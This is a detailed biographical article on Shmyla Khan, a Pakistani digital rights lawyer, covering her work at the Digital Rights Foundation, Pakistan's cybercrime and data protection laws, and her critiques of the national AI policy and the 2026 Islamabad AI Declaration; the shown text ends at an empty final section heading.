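# Shmyla Khan, Pakistani lawyer and digital rights researcher

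## Legal training and career

Shmyla Khan is a Pakistani lawyer who researches and campaigns on digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination as they apply to digital technology. She worked at the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a women-led non-profit in Lahore, from January 2017 or earlier until at least 2022. She has written about Pakistan's cybercrime law, state surveillance, internet shutdowns and women's safety online. Since 2023 she has also written about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Her writing on AI is worth reading largely because she came to the subject from harassment complaints and cybercrime cases, and because she writes from a country that mostly uses technology designed elsewhere.

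### Education and teaching

Khan has a BA-LLB, a combined arts and law degree, from the Lahore University of Management Sciences and an LLM, a master's degree in law, from the University of Michigan. The fullest account of her training is a short, undated speaker biography from siberX, which gives no year for either degree. siberX also mentions earlier research on international law and human rights but does not name an employer or a project.

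She has also taught at university. Another undated biography, from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party, describes her as a project manager at DRF and a "university lecturer on media, gender and technology". siberX and Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) both describe the teaching as past work and give its subject as law, technology and gender. She therefore probably lectured during her earlier job at DRF and had stopped by 2022. None of the three sources names the university.

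### The Digital Rights Foundation

Nighat Dad, a human rights lawyer, founded DRF, which says it began work in 2013. According to her Internet Governance Forum speaker profile, she also sits on the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, and on the UN Secretary-General's advisory panel on AI. DRF works on online harassment, privacy and free expression, and more recently on holding the makers and users of spyware accountable.

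Its best-known service is a telephone helpline for people who face harassment online. Dawn's *Nighat Dad, Pakistan’s digital warrior battling the patriarchy* (2020) credits Dad with founding the country's first such line and describes calls from women who feared that male relatives would kill them. Digital Rights Foundation's *Universal Periodic Review* (2022) reports that complaints rose from 1,283 in 2018 to 2,023 in 2019, 3,298 in 2020 and 4,441 in 2021. Some of that rise may come from more women knowing about the helpline, so it is a poor measure of how fast harassment grew.

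The 2022 document is DRF's submission to the United Nations procedure in which states examine each other's human rights records. In the previous round, other governments had made 302 recommendations to Pakistan. Two dealt specifically with digital rights, one from Australia and one from Canada, and Pakistan rejected both. Khan was research and policy director that year, but DRF submitted the document in its own name alone, and nothing in it can be credited to her personally.

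### Posts at DRF and after

The earliest dated record of Khan at DRF is an open letter to the minister for information technology, which she and Dad signed on behalf of the helpline. Dawn (2017) published it that January. The letter concerned Naila Rind, a master's student at the University of Sindh who had died in her hostel, apparently by suicide. Police said that a lecturer at a private school had blackmailed her for three months with pictures and videos. Parliament had passed a cybercrime law five months earlier that its sponsors had promised would protect women from this kind of abuse. Dad and Khan pointed out that the police had registered the case under a 2009 ordinance that had lapsed years before, rather than the new law.

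Their argument was about enforcement. The government had made a federal agency with regional offices in six cities responsible for enforcing the new law, so women elsewhere had to rely on local police who did not understand it. Nearly half of the complaints to the helpline needed action from that agency. The two lawyers asked the minister to publish the rules under the law and consult on them, to train police and investigators, and to appoint more women and trained counsellors to deal with complainants. In July 2026, Digital Rights Foundation's *PECA* (2026) responded to an acquittal in the case. Its full title returns to the letter's complaint about a law made in the name of protecting women.

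In July 2017, six months after the letter, Khan and her colleague Seerat Khan represented the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) at a two-day event in Islamabad for recipients of an international grant programme. They presented their work on the Hamara Internet ("our internet") project, according to DRF's blog, which does not give Khan's title. The biography that calls her a project manager is undated, so it can only be inferred that she held that role before her directorship.

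The only firm date for Khan's directorship is 2022, when the Internet Health Report interviewed her as DRF's research and policy director. Her biographies on siberX and Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, use the same title, but neither includes a date that shows when she took up the post.

The author's note to Khan's *Global advocacy on AI regulation*, published on 3 December 2023, described her as "a researcher and campaigner for human rights and digital rights issues" and no longer mentioned DRF. If the note reflects her employment, she gave up the directorship between the 2022 interview and that date. But columnists sometimes leave out an employer, and there is no announcement of her departure.

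Later bylines are consistent with the 2023 note. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) described Khan as a "Researcher and Campaigner" on her essay *Digital Governance and the Social Contract*, which is undated but discusses the national AI policy of July 2025. The same label appears with her column *An incomplete future* (March 2026) and her *Ctrl + Press* (May 2026).

The best evidence that she had left the staff is her December 2025 policy paper for DRF, *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan*. It gives staff titles for its two editors, one of them the same Seerat Khan, now research and grants lead, but lists Shmyla Khan only as "Researcher and Author". She evidently still works with DRF, probably on commission. None of these biographies mentions a fellowship or a new employer.

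### Where she has published

Her signed work is spread over newspapers, journals and institutional publications:

- Dawn, a leading English-language daily in Pakistan, carried the 2017 letter with Dad.
- Digital Rights Monitor covers internet governance in Pakistan. Media Matters for Democracy, a non-profit that a group of journalists founded, runs it. As director, Khan wrote an article there on how young Pakistanis form their politics online.
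- The News, another English-language daily, is her most regular outlet. Its archive holds twenty of her columns and lacks at least one, the piece from December 2023.
- The *Harvard Data Science Review*, an MIT Press journal, published Khan's *Unpacking AI Governance From the Margins* (2024) in a special issue. She is the sole author.
- The *South African Journal of International Affairs* published *Reconstructing Elections in a Digital World* (2023), an article of 24 pages that uses international human rights law to think about the regulation of elections and digital technology.
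- UNDP, the UN's development agency, published the essay on digital governance.
- DRF published the December 2025 paper, with money from the European Union and sole responsibility for the contents.

*Effects of Digital Technologies on Africa’s Electoral Democracy* credits the elections article to "Dad, N. and Khan, S.". Given the subject and the co-author, this is very likely Shmyla Khan, but the reference gives only a first initial.

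Her newspaper columns best show her range. Only four of the twenty have artificial intelligence in their summary lines: *Artificial intelligence, real impact* (2024), *Superficial regulation* (2025), *AI’s gendered impact on journalism* (2025) and *An incomplete future*. About half deal with internet shutdowns, platform bans, surveillance and the use of criminal law against speech. Her journal article is about AI governance, but most of her journalism is about what the Pakistani state does to people online. That journalism often discusses two pieces of legislation, one in force and the other in draft for years.

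### The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act

Parliament passed the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) in August 2016. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, described it as Pakistan's first comprehensive cybercrime act and noted that its provisions allowed censorship and surveillance. Most countries punish many of the same offences. Digital Rights Foundation's *Probing Attacks on Journalists* (2025) lists unauthorised access to computers, identity theft, cyber harassment and child pornography among the act's offences.

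The disputes are mostly about three other provisions. Section 20 criminalizes online defamation. DRF reported in its 2022 submission that the section had been used against journalists, opposition politicians and women who had spoken publicly about abuse. A 2022 ordinance extended the section to cover "legal persons" and holders of public office, but the courts struck the ordinance down within months. Section 10, which the submission describes as covering hate speech, was used to arrest members of the Pashtun Tahafuz Movement, a civil rights movement.

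Section 37 lets the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the regulator, remove or block content on broad grounds, including the glory of Islam, the security of the country, and decency or morality. The regulator has used this power against entire services, including TikTok, Tinder and the game PUBG. Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) put the number of blocked web addresses at 418,139 for 2016 to 2020 and at 1,091,095 by June 2021. About 83 per cent of the later total fell under decency and morality, a category that DRF believes most affects material about women and gender minorities, particularly on sexual and reproductive health. Rules issued in 2021 required platforms to take material down within 48 hours or face a complete ban.

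The law has done little for harassment victims. In 2021 the federal Cyber Crime Wing had 15 offices for the whole country. It received over 100,000 complaints of all kinds, opened inquiries into about 15,000, made 1,160 arrests and obtained 28 convictions. Because trials take time, most of those convictions came from earlier complaints, but the proportion is tiny even allowing for the delay. Dad and Khan had described the same weakness in 2017.

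A 2025 amendment widened the law again. The new Section 26-A applies to anyone who intentionally spreads information that they know, or have reason to believe, is false and likely to cause fear, panic or unrest. According to Digital Rights Foundation, the penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of one to two million rupees, or both. PECA does not define "fake" or "likely to cause unrest", so in practice an investigator makes the first decision about what counts as false. Within months, the authorities had used the section against several journalists, including Farhan Mallick, founder of the media outlet Raftar. In March 2025, a court remanded him into custody for four days over allegedly "anti-state" videos.

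In July 2025 an Islamabad magistrate ordered 27 YouTube channels blocked under Section 37. A higher judge set the order aside in September, ruling that a magistrate had no jurisdiction, but added that the telecommunication regulator could still act against the channels itself.

Sentences have since become much heavier. On 24 January 2026 an Islamabad court convicted two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and her husband Hadi Ali Chattha, under PECA. The Express Tribune's *Amnesty condemns convictions of Imaan Mazari, Hadi Chattha* (2026) gives the sentences as ten years, while *Amnesty International urges Pakistan to immediately release Human Rights lawyers* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gives a range of ten to seventeen. Both lawyers were still in prison in September. The 2025 amendments also face a challenge, brought by the journalist Benazir Shah in the Lahore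 High Court. In March 2026 the campaigner Usama Khilji was still urging the judges to hear it (*Firewall confusion*, 2026).

### The personal data protection bill

Pakistan has been much slower to limit what the state and companies may do with personal information. Article 14 of the constitution protects privacy, and the information technology ministry has released one draft data protection bill after another. DRF's main objections to the drafts it had seen by 2022 were that they did not provide for a strong data protection commission and that they required data about people in Pakistan to be stored in the country, known as data localisation. It asked for an independent regulator that could hold both public and private bodies to account.

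That last demand matters because the state already holds so much personal data. A central database contains citizens' biometric details, and people must register with it to vote, open a bank account or buy a SIM card. DRF reports that state-held data has leaked several times and that personal details were later offered for sale online. A 2013 law allows security agencies to obtain warrants to monitor private communications, and a 1996 telecommunications act lets the federal government authorise interception of calls and messages on national security grounds. The government has also bought an 18.5 million dollar web-monitoring system that can inspect the contents of internet traffic.

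In July 2023 the cabinet approved a version of the data protection bill. Freedom House, which called it one of "a string of draconian laws", reported that it was still awaiting parliamentary approval in 2024. In December 2025 Khan wrote that successive governments had failed to pass a data protection law, and in March 2026 she was still complaining that privacy safeguards were missing. It is unconfirmed whether parliament had acted on the bill by late 2026.

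Data localisation has survived through several versions. Its supporters say it protects sovereignty by keeping Pakistani data out of foreign hands. Khan argues that storing data in Pakistan also puts it within reach of the state's surveillance network, and could leave individuals with less control over it than before.

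## Privacy, women's safety and online speech

Khan came to privacy work through harassment cases, as she told Bianca Baldo in an interview for GenderIT, a feminist website on technology. The interview is undated, but Baldo mentions that Pakistan's transgender rights bill had passed the year before, which suggests 2019. Khan recalled that after her master's degree she wanted to work on women's rights and had some experience of workplace harassment cases. Around September 2016, about a month after PECA passed, she heard that DRF was planning a helpline. She expected to work there part-time, but it soon became a full-time job.

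### Data collection and gender

Khan's main point to Baldo was that the same breach of privacy harms some people more than others. If someone gets hold of private pictures, a woman or a queer person will usually suffer much worse blackmail and loss of reputation than a man. She therefore wanted DRF to study what happens to people after a breach and spend less time on privacy as an abstract right.

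Her examples came mostly from the helpline, where the majority of cases involved a breach of privacy and blackmail was among the most common complaints. Members of Facebook groups had posted pages of women's photographs with their phone numbers, and some of the women then received more than 150 calls a day. They turned off their phones, changed their numbers or left the platform, but this did not always work if the person leaking the information knew them. Other people had published the home addresses of women's rights activists and threatened them with rape. Someone attacked a transgender woman after her address and phone number appeared online. Blackmailers also used screenshots of profiles on Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Pakistan still has a colonial-era law against homosexuality, so a man who reports such blackmail risks prosecution.

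These cases show clearly how a phone number or a screenshot can become dangerous. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people who call a harassment helpline are not representative of the public and Khan gave no totals. She said that telecommunication companies commit most privacy violations, but the culprit in every specific case she described was an individual or an online group. A data protection law, which binds companies and public bodies, would do little about an acquaintance who misuses someone's photographs.

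Khan wanted remedies for both problems. PECA already made cyberstalking a crime, so some of the individuals could be prosecuted. For companies and ministries, she wanted the planned data protection law to give each victim redress. She said that women who came to DRF had asked for this because they wanted someone held responsible, which general policies on gender did not do.

She also saw an advantage in the evidence that online abuse leaves. Harassment in an office often has no witnesses, but a victim can show an investigator a message. DRF had "unexpected success" with such cases and looked for an online trace even when most of the abuse had happened offline. This experience also shaped its training for young women. Khan did not want to tell them to stop sharing sexual pictures, so the trainers taught them to ask for consent before passing a picture on. She complained that the police mostly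 used their campaigns to tell women to stay off the internet.

### The argument against safety apps

In a 2022 interview for the Internet Health Report, Khan applied this experience to phone apps that the Pakistani state had sponsored for women's safety. She argued that women who use the apps give up their privacy in return for an "abstract promise of security." Khan thought this showed that officials see security as something people earn by submitting to surveillance. But many women hesitate to ask the state for protection at all. The apps are also designed for danger from strangers in public places, so they cannot help with most violence against women, which happens at home or comes from someone they know. Khan added that she knew very few women who had one of the apps on their phones.

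The best-documented premise is that women have reasons to distrust the authorities. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), when DRF complained about a Facebook account that kept posting derogatory memes about Nighat Dad, the federal agency replied that a public figure like her must get such threats regularly. The journalist Gharida Farooqi complained to the same agency about a politician who had falsely accused her of an affair, and the investigation produced no results. Both complaints concerned online abuse, so they are only indirect evidence about calling the police to a street or a house.

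Khan cited no survey for her claim about who commits the violence. The claim fits the helpline's calls from women afraid of male relatives, but those calls are not enough to show that it is true of the "overwhelming majority" of cases in the country. Her remark about how few women use the apps is an anecdote from her own circle, and a digital rights lawyer's friends are probably warier of such apps than most people.

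How much privacy a woman gives up depends on how an app works. An app that sends her location only when she calls for help reveals far less about her than one that tracks her all day. Khan did not name an app or describe what any of them collected, so her statement that they ask women to give up "all of their privacy" is hard to assess.

The interview did not include a reply from any sponsor or user of the apps. A defender could say that strangers do attack women, though less often, and that a quick way to reach the police could help some women, so an app can be worth having even if it does not prevent domestic violence. Khan's argument works well against a government that presents an app as its answer to violence against women, but it is less convincing against a modest emergency tool that collects little data.

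She objected mainly to the larger promise. In Pakistan and across the subcontinent, she said, people often treat technology as a "silver bullet" for problems with social and historical causes, a belief critics call techno-solutionism. Khan distinguished this from the danger of technologies that are harmful in themselves, such as armed drones. She found drones shocking because people in the United States could use them to kill on the other side of the world, in places they did not understand. A safety app can do harm less directly, because "we attach more promises to it than it can possibly deliver". She also noticed that Pakistanis who could explain in detail what was wrong with drones might not know what facial recognition was.

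### Consultation and the case for a law

Khan also complained that most apps and devices used in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, were designed for somewhere else and adapted later. The foreign companies that build them do consult local groups, but in her experience they hold one conversation and disappear. A year later they return with a different product, without explaining why they ignored the earlier advice. She called the relationship "extractive" because the company gets the expertise for free and has no obligation to respond.

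Khan was asking companies to account for their decisions. A company could fairly say that it cannot follow every group's advice, but it can still explain why it rejected a recommendation. She did not say in the interview who should make companies do this. Without a regulator or a published record of the advice, a company loses very little by staying silent.

She was almost as wary of governments that rush to pass a law. Europe's data protection regulation had encouraged other countries to write their own, and she thought policymakers were treating the passage of a law as an achievement in itself. Anyone who opposed the Pakistani draft was "instantly branded" as uninterested in privacy. But a law can be incomplete or make matters worse, and some problems need several policies or deeper changes. Data localisation is a good example of what she feared.

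This was a more guarded position than the one she had taken with Baldo, when she described a new government bill as "positive movement". The two positions are compatible, since she wanted a law in both interviews. But rejecting a bad bill leaves people whose data leaks with little recourse while there is no law. Khan did not say in 2022 how bad a draft would have to be before having no law was better. Her demand for individual redress in the earlier interview is the closest she came to setting a standard for judging a draft.

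### Young Pakistanis' politics online

Khan's writing on speech begins with what people gain from the internet. In *On the Internet, Young Pakistanis Find Space to Form Politics*, Khan (2021) quoted ten users, most of them students or recent graduates. She argued that research on online politics concentrates on far-right groups and the lonely men who join them, and in Pakistan on the political parties. When women and queer people discuss feminism or trade memes, she wrote, observers tend to treat it as culture or community rather than politics.

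Several of her interviewees had changed their minds online. Sadia, a 21-year-old from Islamabad, had found the word "patriarchy" for something she had experienced all her life. Asad, a journalist in Lahore, used to hold views that he later called fascist, and had grown up believing that the persecution of Ahmedis, a religious minority, was justified. Then he fell in love with a woman he had met on Facebook, who told him that she was an Ahmedi. He began to read about the history of the persecution and eventually moved to the left. Another interviewee, Maryam, pointed out that women whose families restrict their movements can still take part in politics from home.

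The same families often watch their relatives online. Qudsia, a university student, kept one Facebook account for relatives and another for her views against the establishment. Some women on TikTok filmed only their hands or covered their faces. Khan concluded that family backlash restrains many women and queer people more than the "more abstract state" does. Two of the men described being cautious more generally. Asad posted less because he felt watched, and Hamza, a 22-year-old student, wrote political rants on Instagram and then deleted them because he feared getting into trouble.

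Khan interviewed ten users, most of them urban and progressive, so her interviews cannot show how common any of this is. She also included evidence against an overly positive view. Qudsia had become self-righteous online and later found that the politics she had learned there was "detached from reality". On TikTok, Khan found overwhelming resistance to feminism under a well-known feminist slogan. Still, her interviews show what some people would lose if the state blocked a platform or prosecuted its users.

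### The "old government playbook"

The News on Sunday column *Dissenting the digital way*, which discusses the 2024 Indian election, is more openly about the state. Khan probably wrote it, but no byline confirms this. The author's note describes "a researcher and campaigner on human and digital rights issues", almost the same words the newspaper had used for Khan about six months earlier.

*Dissenting the digital way*, published in The News, accepts much of the criticism of social media but argues that it still gives dissenters an outlet. For example, Indian journalists pushed out of the mainstream media found audiences on YouTube. In Pakistan, the government had by then blocked X for over three months and was proposing a new digital authority under PECA, citing safety and misinformation. The article calls this an "old government playbook", in which officials use legitimate fears for women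 and children to win support for laws they want to use against dissent.

There is good evidence that officials have made this appeal. In 2016, NDTV reported that the government had promised PECA would protect citizens from harassment and criminalise online child pornography. Farieha Aziz of the digital rights group Bolo Bhi warned that the section on cyberstalking was so broad that officials could treat criticism as harassment. In February 2025 the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, mentioned harassment and child abuse content when he defended the new amendments, according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *Govt Defends PECA Amendments*. The Express Tribune quoted a minister named Tarar as saying, after a court had banned channels accused of anti-state content, that the legislation would make online spaces safer, particularly for women.

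According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2018), the harassment of women was one of three issues used to rally support for the 2016 law (PECA), along with extremist content and hate speech. The official justification for the law's speech provisions was a counter-terrorism plan that followed the 2014 massacre at a school in Peshawar. Pakistan's official human rights commission, NCHR (2026), found that PECA does address the abuse of women and children, but that vague definitions elsewhere in the law had allowed overreach.

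The case against Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha is a useful test because the state was itself the complainant, as Khilji noted. The cybercrime agency accused Mazari-Hazir of spreading the narratives of banned groups in posts on X between 2021 and 2025, and Chattha of reposting some of them. The judge who convicted them in January 2026 relied on three sections of PECA:

| Section | Offence | Prison term | Fine (rupees) |
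|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Glorification of banned groups or people | 5 years | 5 million |
| 10 | Cyber terrorism | 10 years | 30 million |
| 26-A | False information | 2 years | 1 million |

He acquitted them of hate speech. Press reports differ on whether the terms run consecutively, for a total of seventeen years, or concurrently, for a total of ten. Arab News' *Pakistan court sentences lawyer couple to cumulative 17 years* (2026) reported consecutive terms, while The News' *Imaan, husband awarded 17-year jail terms in tweets case* (2026) reported concurrent ones.

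The judge accepted that democracies need robust criticism but held that these posts had crossed into "subversion, destabilization, or incitement". He named banned groups, some of them violent, such as the Balochistan Liberation Army. A state can reasonably punish people who help violent groups, but the posts described in press reports are much milder than that. According to JURIST's *Pakistan human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Chattha sentenced* (2026), one called on people to demand justice for the detained activist Mahrang Baloch, and the judge treated calling Pakistan a "terrorist state" as an offence under Section 10. He also faulted the couple for blaming the state for forced disappearances without proof. In a statement published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), UN experts objected that free expression should never be conflated with crime, "especially not terrorism".

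The case strongly supports the claim that the state uses PECA against dissent, but not the claim about women and children, because the reported grounds were banned groups, false information and public trust in the army and other institutions. Aziz's warning about the cyberstalking section is more relevant to that second claim, as is the use of PECA's defamation section against women who had spoken about abuse. Officials had promised protection, but the law gave powerful people a way to silence these women's complaints.

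On 17 September the Supreme Court suspended the couple's PECA sentences and granted them bail, but the police arrested them again the same day over a 2025 protest. On 29 October an anti-terrorism court sentenced them to ten years each for allegedly removing security barriers from an Islamabad road in October 2024, when the England cricket team was visiting. Front Line Defenders' *Pakistan*, a joint statement by international organisations, cited reports that the authorities had kept them in a cage-like structure during the trial, held inside a prison. Both deny the charges. Mahmood (2026), in *Imaan Mazari, Hadi Chattha appeal 10-year sentences in IHC*, reported that they appealed on 6 November. Their lawyers argued that the proceedings had resembled a secret trial.

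This makes the column's optimism harder to defend. Its writer called digital dissent "hydra-like" because other people replace those the state silences. That may be true of dissent as a whole, but Mazari-Hazir and Chattha had represented defendants in blasphemy cases and the families of disappeared people, and new accounts on X cannot represent those clients.

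## Essays on governing artificial intelligence

Khan's work on AI regulation takes up a problem she raised about apps in 2022, that most of the technology Pakistanis use comes from abroad. Her article *Unpacking AI Governance From the Margins* appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 1 May 2024. She cites it in her December 2025 policy paper when discussing the difficulty of regulating technology that others have designed and tested elsewhere.

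By the time a foreign system reaches Pakistan, its developers have chosen the training data and run the tests, and regulators in Islamabad have no easy way to inspect either. The state's bluntest tool against foreign platforms so far has been blocking them, which also punishes users. Digital Rights Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025) proposes that Pakistan require the makers of general-purpose models to hand over technical documents on training and evaluation. That would work only if companies cared enough about the Pakistani market to comply. The government would prefer to replace imported AI with local AI, but it also wants developers to use public cloud services and open-source models, many of which are foreign.

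### Constitutional rights and their enforcement

Khan most likely wrote her UNDP essay, *Digital Governance and the Social Contract*, in the second half of 2025. She calls the National AI Policy recent, and the federal cabinet approved it on 30 July 2025, according to ISSI, a research institute in Islamabad. She does not mention the government's February 2026 declaration on AI.

Khan argues that Pakistan already has the principles it needs to govern AI. The 1973 constitution guarantees free expression, access to information, privacy, assembly, association and non-discrimination. Its drafters could not have foreseen a country with nearly 200 million mobile users, but in 2012 the UN Human Rights Council affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. In her view, Pakistan lacks the laws, institutions and procedures to apply these rights to new technology.

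She gives privacy as an example of an old right that judges have extended. Article 14 protects the privacy of the home, and the courts later applied it to communications, most prominently in the Supreme Court's 1997 Benazir Bhutto judgment, which dealt partly with telephone tapping. The judgment supports her argument well because the judges found the principle in the existing text. It also shows that a principle can achieve little alone, since the 1996 telecommunications act still allows interception.

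Khan cites the right to information as an example of a right that still needs a mechanism. She thinks it should include something like Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role AI played in a decision about them. If a welfare office used software to reject an application, a general right to information might get the applicant a copy of the office's rules, but a right like Article 86 would oblige the office to explain the applicant's own case. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and decisions with serious effects, so Pakistan would first have to decide which systems are high-risk. Digital Rights Foundation points out that the national policy uses that term without defining it.

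Khan also suggests algorithmic impact assessments (studies of how an automated system could harm people), independent ethics boards and compulsory public consultation on digital policy. In her view, the state should be able to deny a right only in exceptional circumstances and under effective judicial oversight. She argues that it now does so far too easily, citing mainly internet shutdowns during elections and protests.

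Some campaigners want a new charter of digital rights. Khan sees merits in the idea but thinks a government that put the existing principles into practice would not need one. The constitution is a weaker foundation than this suggests. Article 19 lets the state restrict speech on much the same broad grounds as PECA's blocking section, and Article 14 protects the privacy of the home only "subject to law". A government can therefore restrict a great deal while claiming to follow the constitution. But a charter passed as an ordinary law would rank below the constitution and could not remove these exceptions, so they are a weak argument for adopting one.

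### The National AI Policy 2025

Khan correctly stated that the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) mentions human rights only twice and never mentions the constitution. The phrase "human rights" occurs once in the vision statement and once in an objective on personal data.

Her remark that the policy refers to ethics "perfunctorily" is less fair. The ministry set five ethical objectives and proposed human oversight of high-risk systems, a public register of the AI that public bodies use, penalties for non-compliance, and outside audits with redress when a system goes wrong. If the government did all this, it would meet a good part of Khan's demands. But the policy is not a law, and a citizen cannot sue a ministry under it for failing to publish the register.

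Amnesty International (2025) welcomed a proposed AI bill and the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, the January 2025 law on digitising the state, as steps towards a binding framework. In August 2025, DRF wrote that Pakistan still had no law specifically on AI.

Most of the policy is about growth. Its six pillars cover innovation, public awareness and training, security, AI adoption across sectors, infrastructure and international partnerships. At least 30 per cent of the research budget of Ignite, a state technology fund, would go to a new National AI Fund. The ministry planned centres of excellence in seven cities, along with 3,000 postgraduate scholarships and 20,000 paid internships a year. It also wanted to fund at least 400 AI projects a year, with up to one million rupees each.

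Several of the targets do not match the action plan at the end of the same document:

| Target | Main text | Action plan |
|---|---|---|
| People trained in AI | 200,000 a year | 1 million by 2027 |
| Companies testing products in a supervised "sandbox" by 2027 | 20 in one place, 50 in another | 50 |
| AI patents | 400 a year | 1,000 or 2,000 by 2026 |
| Academic institutions with access to data and computing | 100 | 150, by 2025 or 2026 |

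DRF called the short- and medium-term goals overly ambitious and in some cases impractical, and the table supports this. Training a million people at 200,000 a year would take five years, and some deadlines fell in 2025, only five months after the cabinet's approval.

An AI Council chaired by the IT minister would oversee the plan, and a unit inside the ministry would do the daily work. As the main regulator, the ministry proposed an AI Directorate under a national data protection commission. When the cabinet approved the plan, Parliament had not yet passed the long-delayed data protection bill needed to create that commission.

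The directorate would also write guidelines on disinformation and fake news. Dawn's *Governing AI* said that this language "raises alarms" about free expression, and that the ministry had not explained how the new body would fit with PECA or with the social media regulator proposed in PECA's 2025 amendment. The concern about free expression is one of the more serious objections to the policy, given how the authorities have used PECA's section on false information.

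### The dispute over consultation

Aneel Salman, who chaired the committee behind the policy, defended it in The Express Tribune four days after the cabinet approved it. In *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all*, Salman (2025) wrote that the policy "did not emerge from behind closed doors". By his account, the committee brought together government, technology firms, universities, civil society and the armed forces. Regulators and provincial IT boards also took part, and the telecommunications company Jazz, the industry body GSMA, Google and UNESCO reviewed the document. He insisted that the gender divide and algorithmic bias were "front and centre", and called the planned register and sandboxes "foundational guardrails".

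DRF gave almost the opposite account that month, saying the ministry had excluded civil society, including groups that work on human rights and digital freedoms, from the core consultation. The ministry had not disclosed whom it consulted, how often, or what it did with the advice.

There was some consultation. UN Pakistan described a dialogue on the draft, one of a series UNESCO had arranged, at which Salman and a Jazz executive spoke. DRF had also sent the ministry detailed comments on an earlier draft in July 2023. But the 13 committee members on the published list come mostly from ministries, universities and the technology industry, and none is identified as belonging to a human rights organisation. The organisations Salman names are nearly all public bodies or companies. He may well have heard from many people, but the list supports DRF on who did the drafting.

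### The Islamabad AI Declaration

The government issued its next statement of principle, the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *Islamabad AI Declaration* (2026), on 9 February 2026 at a summit that opened a week of AI events. The declaration has nine short principles, including human accountability, explainable systems, sovereign data and computing led by the private sector. According to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Shaza presents Islamabad AI declaration, outlining Pakistan’s global stance on AI* (2026), the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said officials had finalised the text after deliberations that included a roundtable with more than 40 technology leaders the night before.

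In *An incomplete future*, published three weeks later, Khan welcomed parts of the declaration. It places AI under constitutional authority, which the 2025 policy did not, and requires government systems that affect public rights to be open to audit. But she found no robust framework for holding anyone accountable for keeping these promises. She also thought officials were presenting AI as a "magic wand" for inequality and other problems with deeper causes, a criticism similar to one she made of safety apps in 2022. In her view, a government that treats AI mainly as a source of growth has little reason to hold companies to account.

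Salman's article shows the optimism she had in mind. He wrote that AI could raise Pakistan's GDP by up to 12 per cent and create more than 3.5 million jobs by 2030, but gave no source for either figure.

### Whose sovereignty over data

Khan's most original objection is to the word "sovereignty". In the declaration, the government promises to manage the data of the nation, the state and its citizens under Pakistan's laws and "sovereign interests". Her argument against data localisation also applies here, because the state can gain control over data while the people described in the data lose control of it.

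The data protection bills, not the declaration, would require data to be stored in Pakistan, and Khan interprets the declaration in light of those bills. Supporters of localisation have a point, since Pakistanis have even less influence over foreign governments and companies than over their own state. Good privacy laws would probably matter more than where the servers are, and without them Khan's worry was reasonable.

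The 2025 policy is further evidence for this. The ministry's measures of progress under the security pillar include a mechanism to link the existing systems of the tax authority, the national identity database, hospitals, schools and ministries so that they can share data in real time.

Khawaja has since offered a partial answer. Dunya News' *Pakistan building digital infrastructure to support inclusive, trusted AI services* (2026) reports a speech in Seoul in which she described WASL, a planned data exchange between public institutions. The system will encrypt and log every transaction and build in citizens' consent, and people will keep control over who sees their data. These protections are useful against a careless or dishonest official but less so against a government that changes the rules, and consent means little if people cannot refuse it without losing a service.

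### The Pakistan Digital Authority as a watchdog

The Digital Nation Pakistan Act provides for a Pakistan Digital Authority, which the government has asked to put some of the declaration's principles into practice. Khan doubted that the authority could be an independent watchdog and feared it would be a "bureaucratic extension of the state". A statement on Tech Destination describes it as the national authority responsible for AI governance and regulatory oversight. The authority's chair, Sohail Munir, said in the statement that Pakistan would govern AI "rigorously".

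Later reports mostly support Shmyla Khan's doubts. Babar Khan (2026), in *Pakistan Digital Authority to oversee data governance under proposed national policy*, described the authority as operating under the IT ministry. In September a cabinet minister chaired a meeting on the authority, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt advancing national digital master plan* (2026). The authority's chairman also has a seat on the planned AI Council, under the IT minister. An authority that reports to a ministry can still do honest technical work, but it will struggle to stop a project its minister wants.

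Sheikh (2026) noted in *New toy, old system* that the authority was also still hiring, and by August was advertising for an adviser to help set up standards and oversight for AI.

In December the government amended its rules of business to require federal bodies to consult the IT ministry on decisions about AI, cybersecurity and the data they hold, as Malik reported in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI* (2026). The amendment may prevent ministries from buying incompatible or insecure systems. But the IT ministry also promotes AI, which makes it a poor substitute for the independent check Khan wanted. Dunya News' *Regulatory authority planned to oversee data governance in federal institutions* (2026) described a plan to require each federal agency to appoint a chief data officer to report on compliance. These officers would not be independent either, because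 they would work inside the agencies they monitor.

### Water and climate

Khan called AI's environmental harm one of the most glaring omissions in Pakistan's debate about the technology. Data centres can use a great deal of water for cooling, and Pakistan is short of water and losing its glaciers. She wanted anyone discussing AI to ask whether its gains justify that harm.

She is right that the declaration omits the subject, as it mentions neither climate nor water. The 2025 policy is a little better. In it, the ministry listed climate change among the problems AI could help with and promised in general terms to protect the environment throughout a system's life, but did not mention the water that data centres use. DRF had raised concerns about water use, carbon emissions and electronic waste in August 2025, and asked for compulsory environmental assessments of large AI projects. It added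 that data localisation would increase demand for data centres inside Pakistan. Data localisation, which Khan distrusts on privacy grounds, could therefore also worsen the water problem.

She did not try to answer her own question, which would require knowing how many data centres the government plans, where they will be built and how operators will cool them. Farming uses the vast majority of Pakistan's water, so even a large number of new data centres would probably add little to the national total. The risk is greater in cities where water is already short and a data centre could compete with households for it.

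### Progress by late 2026

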